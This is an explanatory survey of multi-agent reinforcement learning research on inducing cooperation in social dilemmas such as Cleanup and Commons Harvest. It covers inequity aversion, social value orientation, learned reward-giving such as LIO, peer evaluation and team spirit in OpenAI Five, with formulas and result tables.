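In Commons Harvest the pattern was reversed. Giving all five agents the advantageous term produced a small improvement, while the disadvantageous term produced a much larger one, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined others that harvested apples too quickly, and they learned to hold back. With α = 5, a rival whose trace is 10 higher reduces the agent's reward by 12.5 on every step. A fine takes 1 from the agent and 50 from the rival, which more than erases the rival's lead.

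A successful fine destroys 51 units of reward in total, as much as the group gets from 51 apples. Apple consumption rose far more than collective return, and Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient.

Three small two-player games tested whether the preferences made agents behave like people in economic experiments. Each player was in its own room with a button that could move, add or remove apples. Selfish agents almost never pressed it. Agents with the advantageous term pressed it to give the other player apples, even from their own supply. Agents with the disadvantageous term pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, which reduced the inequality between them but gained the agents nothing.

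### Why the timing of the penalty matters

A selfish agent could in principle learn restraint without a social preference, since it also loses reward when the apples run out. But this loss comes late. In Commons Harvest, an apple with one neighbour takes about 200 steps to grow back, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 200 steps away counts for only 13% of its value. The agent also has to work out which of its many past actions caused the shortage. An inequity penalty arrives almost at once, when the agent starts to earn more or less than a rival.

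To test this explanation, Hughes and colleagues kept the penalties but delayed them. In Cleanup, the delay removed the benefit of the advantageous term. In Commons Harvest, the disadvantageous term led to effective policing only if the penalty coincided with the overeating. The agents' preferences hadn't changed, so it isn't enough for the objective to include other agents' rewards; the learning algorithm also has to connect the penalty with the action that caused it.

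The delay test shows that inequity aversion needs everyone's rewards for every step. End-of-episode totals would not be enough, because they do not show when an agent pulled ahead. The rewards have to arrive live only if the policy takes them as input. Otherwise, an algorithm that trains on recorded episodes could use a log of the rewards to attach each penalty to the correct step afterwards.

Hughes and colleagues also explain the split between the two games with a simple model. Over a short stretch of play, before defection has done its damage, each defector earns d and each cooperator earns c, with d > c. Let x be the share of the group that cooperates. The group's average reward is d − x(d − c), so a defector is ahead of the average by x(d − c). An advantageous penalty with weight β reduces the defector's payoff to

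$$d - \beta x\,(d-c)$$

while cooperators, who are never ahead, still get c. Cooperating then pays better when βx > 1. The model requires only that the weight be positive, but since x cannot exceed 1, the two payoffs cross only if β is above 1. That is stricter than the 0.4 of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator gained the agent 2 and put it 5 ahead. Here the gain from defecting is equal to the lead over a cooperator. The repeated charging through the trace can supply the extra weight. If it brings the effective β to 2, cooperation sustains itself once more than half the group cooperates.

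With the disadvantageous term, the penalties depend on how far cooperators are behind the average, which is (1 − x)(d − c). Everyone's payoff falls, because cooperators are unhappy and defectors get fined. If b_C and b_D are the rates at which cooperators and defectors lose out, cooperating pays better when

$$(b_D - b_C)(1-x) > 1$$

This holds when few agents cooperate and fails as x approaches 1. In the model, therefore, the advantageous term can preserve existing cooperation. Fines can start cooperation when no agents cooperate, but they never make it universal. Hughes and colleagues say that early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup and mostly defectors in Commons Harvest, which matches the results.

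The model assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this: the behaviour that keeps an agent away from the police officer may itself be cooperative, and agents that fine others may avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation.

### Social value orientation

Inequity aversion has equality as its only target. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent have its own target, using a concept from social psychology called social value orientation. They describe how reward is divided between agent i and the rest by an angle:

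$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

The numerator is the average reward of the other agents. The angle is 0° if agent i gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the average of the others, and 90° if it gets nothing while they get something. Each agent has a target angle, and its utility falls as the actual angle moves away from it:

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\right|$$

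The weight w sets how much the target matters. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic, those with 45° prosocial, and those with 90° altruistic. Like Hughes and colleagues, they smooth the rewards over time, so their method also needs every agent's reward at each step.

McKee and colleagues use "prosocial" for an agent that aims for an equal split, whereas Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agent aims for a large total. The angle depends only on proportions, so rewards of 1 each meet a 45° agent's target just as well as 3 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give 45°, so both are equilibria if w is large enough, as with the advantageous term. A 90° agent always cooperates if w is large enough, because cooperating brings the angle 45° closer to its target whatever the partner does.

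McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target. In mixed populations, the targets varied around an average, with standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives the average results at the end of training:

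| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
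| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

(Equality means little for the Cleanup groups that earned almost nothing.)

Agents with a 45° target did barely better than selfish ones, perhaps because equally low rewards for everyone also met that target. McKee and colleagues had also chosen w by testing populations of altruists, and that value may not have suited agents with other targets.

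The uniform altruists earned a lot in HarvestPatch but divided it very unequally. Most agents in these populations worked for the group, but someone still had to collect the reward, so a few specialised in eating the apples, against their own preferences. McKee and colleagues see this as a form of the lazy agent problem, in which some agents trained on a shared reward stop learning to do the task themselves. Collective return doesn't show how evenly the reward is divided, so they also compared median returns. Mixed populations had a median of 27.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 in Cleanup, compared with 15.8 and 4.2 for uniform ones.

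It is harder to say how much of this came from the mixing. There was no uniform population at 75° to compare with the best mixed ones, and two-thirds of the uniform populations had targets of 0° or 45°, targets that did badly anyway. A better test is whether, for a given average, a wider spread of targets raises the median return. In HarvestPatch, it did so slightly when the average was high (p = 0.03). In Cleanup, the same effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). The evidence for strong but incomplete altruism is therefore better than the evidence for diversity itself.

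The targets affected individual agents' behavior. In one mixed population per game, both with an average target of 75°, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and more often left the last apple in a patch. They also tended to go to the river while apples were still in view. Overall, agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets specified. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) studied the link between varied preferences and varied policies, with the goal of training agents that can cope with unfamiliar partners.

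Inequity aversion and a 45° target both treat a gap in rewards as a sign that someone is defecting. This fails if some agents earn less than others even when nobody defects. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a modified Prisoner's Dilemma in which one suspect has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence. If both stay silent, the suspect with the record gets −6 and the other gets −1. If the suspect with the record testifies while the other stays silent, they get −5 and −3 respectively. Testifying narrows the gap from 5 to 2, so a penalty for being behind gives this agent an extra reason to defect.

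To fix this, Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's trace to the range between its own lowest and highest values so far. In the example, rescaling makes the game symmetric again. Both suspects score 0.67 for mutual silence, and a suspect who testifies against a silent partner scores 1 while the partner scores 0.

### Evolved and measured preferences

In all these methods, the designer chooses the form of the preference and its weights. Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to set them instead. Each agent had a policy network and a very small reward network, which took all the players' reward traces as input and produced an extra reward that was added to the agent's own. The policy network learned within and across episodes in the usual way, while the reward network's weights evolved more slowly.

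When each agent had its own reward network, selected for that agent's success, the networks evolved to reward selfish behaviour. In Cleanup, these agents did no better than agents without a reward network, whose collective return was about 0. Cooperation emerged when the algorithm grouped agents that had recently been similarly cooperative. It also emerged without such grouping when all five players in an episode shared a reward network selected for the group's total return. The shared network performed as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed inequity aversion in both games.

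The evolved preferences differed between games. In Cleanup, an agent only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which is close to Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula. The network for Commons Harvest combined two terms of opposite sign, perhaps to discourage others from eating too much. Wang and colleagues stated that they had assumed "perfect knowledge of other agents' rewards", and that real systems typically lack it. They made the assumption to separate the effects of evolution from those of signal quality. As a next step, they proposed noisy or partly hidden signals, comparable to a smile or a frown.

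In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) took a weight from human data instead. In an experiment, 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner too. Mehta and Shah estimated how much less happy people were about a partner's bad outcome when they had made the choice themselves. They then used the estimate, 1.118, as the weight on a penalty for agents whose gambles left a partner with less than the lottery's average payout. The agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. With a weight of 1, they chose it 39.8% of the time. But the estimate was far from statistically significant (p = 0.44), and each condition was trained only once, so the close match could easily be luck. Calculating this penalty also requires the partner's payoff.

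### Altruism and fairness in one utility

The prosocial sum rewards a large total however unequal it is, and inequity aversion is content with equal poverty. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two aims. Their paper has a 2022 conference header but went online in July 2026, and its comparisons are with methods from 2018 and earlier. For two agents with positive returns, the utility is

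$$u_i = \left[(1-\kappa)\,R_i^{\,\rho} + \kappa\,R_j^{\,\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

As before, κ is the weight on the other agent. The fairness setting ρ controls how far one agent's gain can make up for the other's loss. At ρ = 1, the formula is Peysakhovich and Lerer's weighted sum. As ρ falls, the smaller return counts for more, and in the limit only the smaller one matters. With κ = 0.5, returns of 90 and 10 are worth 50 at ρ = 1, about 30 as ρ approaches 0, and 10 in the limit. Returns of 50 and 50 are always worth 50. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but in their formula that is ρ = 1.)

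The returns are discounted sums of future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues' traces are computed from past rewards. The algorithm computes the utility from recorded episodes and updates the policy using this utility instead of the agent's own return.

In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used κ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, so the agents put more weight on the partner than on themselves. With these settings in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 3 and defecting against a cooperator is worth about 0.01, because the partner's reward of zero greatly lowers the score. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0.84 and mutual defection is worth 1, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but only narrowly.

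The experiments had two agents. Cleanup was harder than usual, because the cleaning action failed half the time. Wei and colleagues trained each method ten times in Cleanup but only once in Commons Harvest, where they used ρ = 0.6:

| Method | Cleanup: collective return per step | Cleanup: equality | Cleanup: runs in which both agents cleaned | Commons Harvest: collective return per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
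| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |

(Equality here runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1.)

Maximising the average of both rewards is the same as being prosocial with κ = 0.5. In every Cleanup run, agents that did this split into one that cleaned and one that ate, and the eater got nearly all the reward. Agents with the combined utility avoided this split in nine runs out of ten and got more apples per unit of cleaning. The advantage was smaller when the cleaning action worked normally. Both agents then cleaned in six runs out of ten with the combined utility, compared with three with inequity aversion.

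In Cleanup, raising κ made agents clean more, but equality collapsed when κ became very high. Lowering ρ left total cleaning about the same but divided the work and the apples more evenly. In Commons Harvest, altruism accounted for most of the effect, and moving ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference.

The comparison with inequity aversion is narrower than it appears in the table. Hughes and colleagues used five agents, which succeeded in Commons Harvest through fining. Wei and colleagues used only two, leaving fewer opportunities to free-ride unnoticed, and they list as a weakness that their agents rarely punish anyone. They also ran each method only once in Commons Harvest, so it is unclear how reliable the ranking is.

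To compute the new utility, as with the earlier ones, an agent must know the other agents' rewards. Wei and colleagues include this in their basic description of the learning problem, where each agent "knows how much the other agents are rewarded".

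## From 2018: agents that pay one another

The agents in the previous section cooperate because a designer made them value one another's rewards. From 2018, researchers also tried leaving agents selfish and paying them to cooperate. The payment can come from an outside program or from the other agents. The payer has to work out what to pay for, and it can't tell whether a payment worked until the recipient has learned from it.

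### An outside planner

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adds a planner to several social dilemmas. The planner watches what the players do, then gives each one an extra reward or punishment to maximise V, the sum of the players' original rewards. If there were no limit on these extra rewards, the planner could give each player the total of the others' rewards, so that everyone maximised the same sum, as prosocial agents with κ = 0.5 do. In the experiments, it had to learn how much to reward or punish each player, up to a limit of 3 per player.

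Ordinary reinforcement learning is badly suited to this task. V counts only the original rewards, so a payment doesn't change V in the round when the planner makes it. It changes V later, through what the players learn. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead. It assumes that player i, whose policy depends on adjustable parameters θ_i, will take a small step of size η towards higher total reward:

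$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\left(V_i + V_i^{p}\right)$$

Here V_i is player i's expected original reward and V_i^p is its expected payment from the planner. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. The planner adjusts its payments to raise V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, …, θ_N + Δθ_N), the players' total expected original reward after their next update.

In Baumann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. A player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, but each switch from defection to cooperation adds 2 to the pair's total. A bonus for cooperating shifts the player's next update towards cooperation, which raises the total, so the planner increases the bonus. Once the bonus exceeds 1, a player gets more by cooperating than by defecting.

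Each player began by cooperating with probability 0.25 and played for 4,000 episodes. In one test, Baumann and colleagues then switched the planner off and ran another 4,000. The table shows the final probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs:

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
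| After switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Without the planner, cooperation survived only in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. It collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, it averaged 53.8%, but runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in Chicken either, so cooperation may still have been slowly declining when it was measured.

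The planner at first rewarded cooperation. Once most players cooperated, it could hand out less by punishing the few defections than by rewarding everyone else, so it stopped giving bonuses. When the planner was left on, the amount it handed out per round then fell towards zero as defections became rare.

A planner that could only move reward between the players did worst in the Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention there is to make joint hunting more attractive and joint foraging less attractive to both players, which redistribution cannot do. The average cooperation rate of 69.2% and its standard deviation of 45.3 points are consistent with seven runs of almost full cooperation and three of almost none.

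The main version of the planner has access to the players' policy parameters and exact expected rewards. When it had to estimate the expected rewards from play, it did worse and gave out more reward, averaging 3.31 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma compared with 0.77. Baumann and colleagues describe how a planner could infer the players' policies from their actions, but left testing this for later work. Even then, the planner would need to know every player's reward, because it maximises the sum of these rewards.

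### Gifts as ordinary actions

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) removed the planner and let the agents reward one another. They gave each of ten agents in Commons Harvest a gifting beam in addition to the usual beam for removing rivals. Firing the gifting beam sent a reward of 1, split equally among the agents within range. Each agent used the same algorithm, a deep Q-network, to learn when to fire it and how to move.

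These agents can change one another's rewards without being able to read them. They cannot observe one another's actions directly or tell one another apart. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for who bears the cost of a gift:

| Rule | Cost of a gift of 1 to the giver | Effect on the group's total reward | Result in Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 from its own reward | None | Brief dip, then quick recovery |
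| Fixed budget | 1 from a gift budget of 40 per episode | Adds 1 | Same collapse as without gifts |
| Replenishable budget | 1 from a gift budget that grows by 1 for every two apples eaten | Adds 1 | Same collapse as without gifts |

All groups performed similarly for the first 1,000 episodes. The agents without gifts and those with budgets then went through the collapse that Perolat and colleagues had found, which lasted roughly from episode 1,500 to 3,500. The zero-sum group largely avoided it and reached its final performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. Every group eventually limited its harvest by removing rivals with the other beam.

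Lupu and Precup explain the zero-sum agents' results mostly by what they learned early in training, rather than by generosity. At that stage, agents choose many actions at random, including gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, an agent loses reward whenever a random gift reaches someone. It can avoid this by removing nearby agents, and since the gift beam and the removal beam have the same range, it soon learns to aim well. By the time apples became scarce, the zero-sum agents had already learned how to reduce the number of harvesters. During most of the period when the other groups collapsed, the zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as the agents without gifts, yet removed more rivals.

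Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. Lupu and Precup took saved copies of the agents from different stages of training and ran them with both beams disabled. Between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, the zero-sum agents sometimes left isolated apples alone, while the others took them. But this restraint disappeared with further training, and under all three rules, agents almost stopped giving. (Agents with an empty budget still fired the gifting beam occasionally, as a way to do nothing.)

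The experiment therefore doesn't show agents learning to give rewards in exchange for cooperation. Lupu and Precup suggest that lasting exchange would require agents to recognise those who accept gifts without giving any, which their agents could not do.

Later work has kept the zero-sum principle but changed what agents decide. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward into shares for itself and the others, based on an estimate of its relationship with each. The shares add up to 1, so the group's total stays the same. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) uses the zero-sum and fixed-budget rules, but makes giving a separate yes-or-no choice so that an agent can give and move in the same step.

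### Gifts in the Stag Hunt

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that adding zero-sum gifts to a single-round game creates no new equilibria in deterministic strategies. An agent earns more by keeping the gift, whatever the others do, so nobody gives at equilibrium. Gifts can therefore only affect which of the existing equilibria the agents reach as they learn.

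They tested this in the Stag Hunt from the previous section, where joint hunting pays 2 each and foraging pays 1. The reward for hunting alone was −2, −6 or −10, and each agent could add a gift of 10 to its action. The table gives the share of 1,024 runs that ended in joint hunting:

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone pays −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Hunting alone pays −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
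| Hunting alone pays −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten repeated rounds, −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone led to a large loss, and they had to be larger as that loss grew. But even with gifts, agents failed to learn to hunt together in about four out of five two-player runs.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the recipient's risk. A gift of 10 raises the payoff for hunting alone from −6 to 4, but it also raises the payoff for foraging from 1 to 11. In a one-round game, the gift can't depend on the recipient's action, so it raises the value of both actions equally and foraging keeps the same advantage. The improvement must have another cause, possibly the way losing the reward it gives away changes the giver's own learning. In the repeated game, an agent can make its gifts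 depend on its partner's earlier actions, so gifts could work there as Wang and colleagues suggest.

### Peer evaluation

Agents that can choose whether to give tend to learn not to. Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, made the transfer automatic. After every step, each agent k sends its peers, the agents that affect what it observes, a number that measures how much better or worse the step turned out than it had expected:

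$$z_k = r_k + \gamma\,\max_{a'} Q_k(o_k', a') - Q_k(o_k, a_k)$$

The first two terms are the reward the sender just received and the discounted value of its new situation, and the last is the value it had expected from its action. Each recipient averages the numbers it receives, multiplies the average by a weight w and adds the result to its own reward.

Hostallero and colleagues show the effect on the same Prisoner's Dilemma that Baumann and colleagues used. Each cell gives one agent's original reward, followed by its reward after the evaluations:

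| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 → 3.11 | 0 → 0.10 |
| Agent defects | 4 → 1.11 | 1 → −1.90 |

The numbers fit a weight of 1 and a partner that expects about 2.89 from cooperating and 3.90 from defecting. If the agent defects against a cooperator, the partner gets 0 instead of the expected 2.89 and sends an evaluation of −2.89, which leaves the agent with 4 − 2.89 = 1.11. Cooperating now gives the agent 2 more than defecting, whatever the partner does. The margin is the same as if the agent maximised the sum of both rewards, because in a one-step game the evaluation is the partner's reward minus an amount that the agent's current action cannot change.

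In longer games, the evaluation also includes expected future rewards. Hostallero and colleagues tested this with eight agents in a ring that passed gems along to meet individual targets. Every transfer carried a penalty of 1 for both the sender and the receiver. Agents with peer evaluation earned more than independent learners and more than agents trained on a joint reward with QMIX, a method for fully cooperative teams. They also outperformed agents that sent their raw rewards instead of evaluations. Those agents' performance fell after the first quarter of training, which Hostallero and colleagues attribute to the raw reward reflecting the penalty for a transfer immediately and the benefit only later.

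Each agent needs two networks. One learns from the agent's original reward and produces the evaluations, and the other learns from the altered reward and chooses actions. With a single network, the evaluations an agent received would influence those it sent. In a game where predators had to give up energy to catch prey together, single-network agents learned to save their energy. Agents with two networks learned to hunt, and agents that sent raw rewards also learned to, but took longer.

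The results come from five or six runs per method, and there is no proof that the learning process converges. Peer evaluation also depends on agents reporting their evaluations honestly and adding the evaluations they receive to their own rewards. An agent does not have to reveal its raw reward, but the number it sends at each step contains that reward.

### Why learners stop giving

In the one-shot Escape Room from the section on Nash Q-learning, the agent that pulls the lever gets −1 and the agent at the open door gets 10. If the agent at the door pays the lever-puller any amount between 1 and 10, both are better off than if neither pulls the lever. For example, if it pays 2, it keeps 8 and the lever-puller ends up with −1 + 2 = 1.

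An ordinary learner has trouble discovering this. Suppose agent 1 has an extra action that sends a reward of 2 to agent 2, and agent 2 happens to pull the lever while exploring. Agent 1 gets 10 at the door whether or not it pays, so paying reduces its return for that episode by 2. Paying makes agent 2 more likely to pull the lever in future, but only after agent 2 has updated its policy, usually many times. Reinforcement learning evaluates an action by the rewards that follow in the same episode, so agent 1's updates include the loss of 2 but not the later benefit.

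Yang and colleagues say this is why a give-reward action is not enough. It also fits the decline in giving in Lupu and Precup's experiment. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) points out that refining the learning algorithm doesn't remove the underlying conflict, because each agent still optimises only its own return.

### Learning to Incentivize Others

In Yang and colleagues' algorithm, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent chooses actions with an ordinary policy and rewards other agents through a second neural network with its own parameters η_i. This network is the incentive function mentioned in the first section. Its outputs are rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum, so an agent can't use it to punish others.

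Write g_ij(o_i, a_−i) for the payment from agent i to agent j, given agent i's observation and the others' actions. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. At each time step, agent j receives its reward from the environment plus everyone's payments to it:

$$r_j^{\text{total}} = r_j + \sum_{i \neq j} g_{ij}(o_i, a_{-i};\, \eta_i)$$

2. Each agent updates its policy to increase this total. With learning rate β, the new parameters are

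$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_j(a_t^j \mid o_t^j)\; G_t^j$$

   where G_t^j is the discounted total reward from step t onwards. Actions followed by large totals become more likely.

3. The agents play a fresh episode with their updated policies.

4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward from the environment in the fresh episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first one.

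The payments are part of G_t^j, so the recipient's new parameters depend on the giver's incentive function. The giver can therefore trace the effect of a payment through the recipient's update:

$$\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} \hat J_i$$

Here Ĵ_i is agent i's expected return from the environment in the fresh episode. The first factor describes how a change in the payments alters the recipient's new policy, and the second describes how a change in that policy alters the giver's return. In Escape Room, a larger payment for pulling the lever makes the recipient more likely to pull it, and the giver earns more when the recipient does, so following the gradient increases the payment.

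Baumann and colleagues' planner uses a similar calculation, but it predicts the players' next update and tries to raise their total reward. An LIO agent waits for the players to update and tries to raise its own return. When Yang and colleagues used the same episode for the players' update and the giver's in a version of Escape Room, the giver earned less and gave away more reward than necessary.

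The calculation is simple enough to do by hand in Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, where both agents get −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3. Defecting gains an agent 1 whatever its partner does. If the giver pays η_C for cooperation and η_D for defection, the recipient's probability of cooperating changes at each update in proportion to

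$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$$

Without payments, an agent earns 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, so it learns to cooperate less. Its partner always gains 2 when it cooperates, so each update to the partner's payments raises η_C, the payment for cooperating, and lowers η_D, the payment for defecting. Once η_C exceeds η_D by more than 1, the recipient begins to cooperate more. Yang and colleagues prove that when both agents pay each other this way, they converge to mutual cooperation, though the proof leaves out the cost of giving.

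### The cost of giving

LIO charges the incentive function for each payment, but does not subtract the payment from the reward that trains the giver's policy. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy shouldn't bear the cost because it doesn't decide what to pay. The charge is

$$\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j \neq i} |g_{ij,t}|$$

where α sets how much payments matter to the giver. The results are sensitive to this setting. If α is too large, the charge drives payments to zero before the recipients have had time to respond. If it is zero, agents may pay for things that don't help them.

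Yang and colleagues set α to 1 in Escape Room, although the agents learned from the cost more slowly than from the benefit. In Cleanup, they set α to 0.0001, so a payment of 1 counted as a cost of only 0.0001 to the giver. LIO payments in Cleanup are closer to Lupu and Precup's budgeted gifts than to zero-sum ones, since the recipient gains far more than the giver loses.

### Results in Escape Room and Cleanup

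Yang and colleagues ran each method 20 times in Escape Room. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, one of them at the lever, and 8 with three agents, two of them at the lever. LIO agents converged near both values:

| Method | Result in Escape Room |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient, no payments | Negative collective return |
| Policy gradient with give-reward actions | Sometimes solved, with large differences between runs |
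| LOLA with give-reward actions | Sometimes solved, with large differences between runs |
| LIO | Close to 9 with two agents and 8 with three |
| Decentralised LIO | Solved both games, but more slowly |

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) also anticipates how a partner will learn, but influences the partner through its ordinary actions. Here, Yang and colleagues added actions that let it send rewards.

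In each LIO group, one agent came to specialise in going to the door and paid the rest to pull the lever. The incentive function could pay at most 2, so the agent at the door kept most of the 10. Coco-Q would instead transfer 5.5 and leave two agents with 4.5 each. LIO maximises each giver's own return and does not reward an even split.

A lopsided version of the game shows this more clearly. Only agent 1 can use the door and only agent 2 can pull the lever, and agent 2 is an ordinary learner that cannot pay anyone. The pair quickly reached a total reward near 9, but agent 2's average reward stayed below zero even with the payments. Once agent 2 had got used to pulling the lever and was exploring less, agent 1 could pay it less than the 1 it lost by pulling. Agent 2 would have done better by staying put, so an agent can also use an incentive function to exploit the recipient. LOLA found the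 cooperative solution in only two of 20 runs of this game.

In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues trained pairs of agents five times on each of two small maps. One LIO agent learned to clean the river, while the other ate nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their collective return approached that of a centralised learner trained on the joint reward. Ordinary agents learned to clean, but then both competed for the apples. Agents with give-reward actions and inequity-averse agents also earned less than the LIO pairs.

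The comparison has some limits. LIO agents could pay others while losing almost none of their own reward, whereas agents in the baseline with fixed-size gifts lost the full amount they gave. The inequity-averse agents used the weight of 0.05 on advantageous inequity that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for groups of five. Five runs are also few for a method whose behaviour changes during training. In one run, an agent learned to clean and then stopped for a while, which Yang and colleagues say can happen when an agent receives payments for the wrong actions.

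Yang and colleagues tested what the eater was rewarding by pairing it with scripted partners at different stages of its training. Up to about episode 35,000, it gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for a cleaning beam that missed the waste. After episode 40,000, it also rewarded misses. Its real partner rarely missed by then, so the eater probably no longer got the experience it needed to tell the two apart. More exploration would help it keep doing so, but would also make agents stray from cooperation more often.

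In a published review for NeurIPS 2020, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer suggested that the roles in Escape Room emerged because giving became expensive for the lever-pullers. The reviewer expected cheaper payments to lead to less distinct roles and a much lower collective return. The Cleanup results are some evidence against this, since the agents there divided the work even though payments cost them almost nothing. But Cleanup is a different game, and varying α in Escape Room would test the idea directly.

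### What the giver needs to know

The standard version of LIO assumes that each giver has a perfect model of the other agents' policy parameters and learning updates. In the decentralised version, agent i estimates these. After each episode, it finds the policy parameters that make agent j's actions most likely, given what agent j observed. It then simulates agent j's next update from these parameters and uses the simulated update in place of the real one when it adjusts its payments.

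To run the simulation, the giver needs to know the following about each recipient:

- its observations at every step, since the policy chooses actions based on them
- its actions
- its individual rewards from the environment
- that it learns by reinforcement learning

The giver needs to know the recipient's rewards because the recipient learns from its total reward, and the giver already knows only the part it paid. For example, if pulling the lever reduced agent 2's reward by 5 instead of 1, agent 1 would need to know that a payment of 2 was no longer enough. Yang and colleagues consider this information necessary for any rational use of incentives. The giver also needs the reward for each step rather than a total for the episode, because the simulated update has to link each action to the rewards that followed it.

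## From 2019: how much reward must be shared

LIO agents work out how much reward to give a partner for each action they want from it. A simpler rule makes every agent share a set fraction of its reward, regardless of how anyone acted. If the fraction is too small, agents still gain more by defecting, and if it is too large, an agent can hardly tell which rewards came from its own actions.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

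OpenAI Five was a program that played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe its training. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a character, called a hero. Some rewards went to the whole team, such as 5 for winning. Others went only to the hero responsible, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold it collected or −1 for dying. The training program then mixed the heroes' rewards:

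$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Here ρ_i is the hero's own raw reward, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, and τ is a setting called team spirit. At τ = 0, each hero learns only from its own reward, and at τ = 1, all five receive the average.

One developer trained all five heroes and wanted the team to win, so τ = 1 was the real objective. The developer nevertheless started training with τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 over the ten-month project. In a second, shorter run, the developer raised τ from 0.3 to 0.8 after about two weeks, and the heroes matched the skill of those from the first run before the planned increase to 1.

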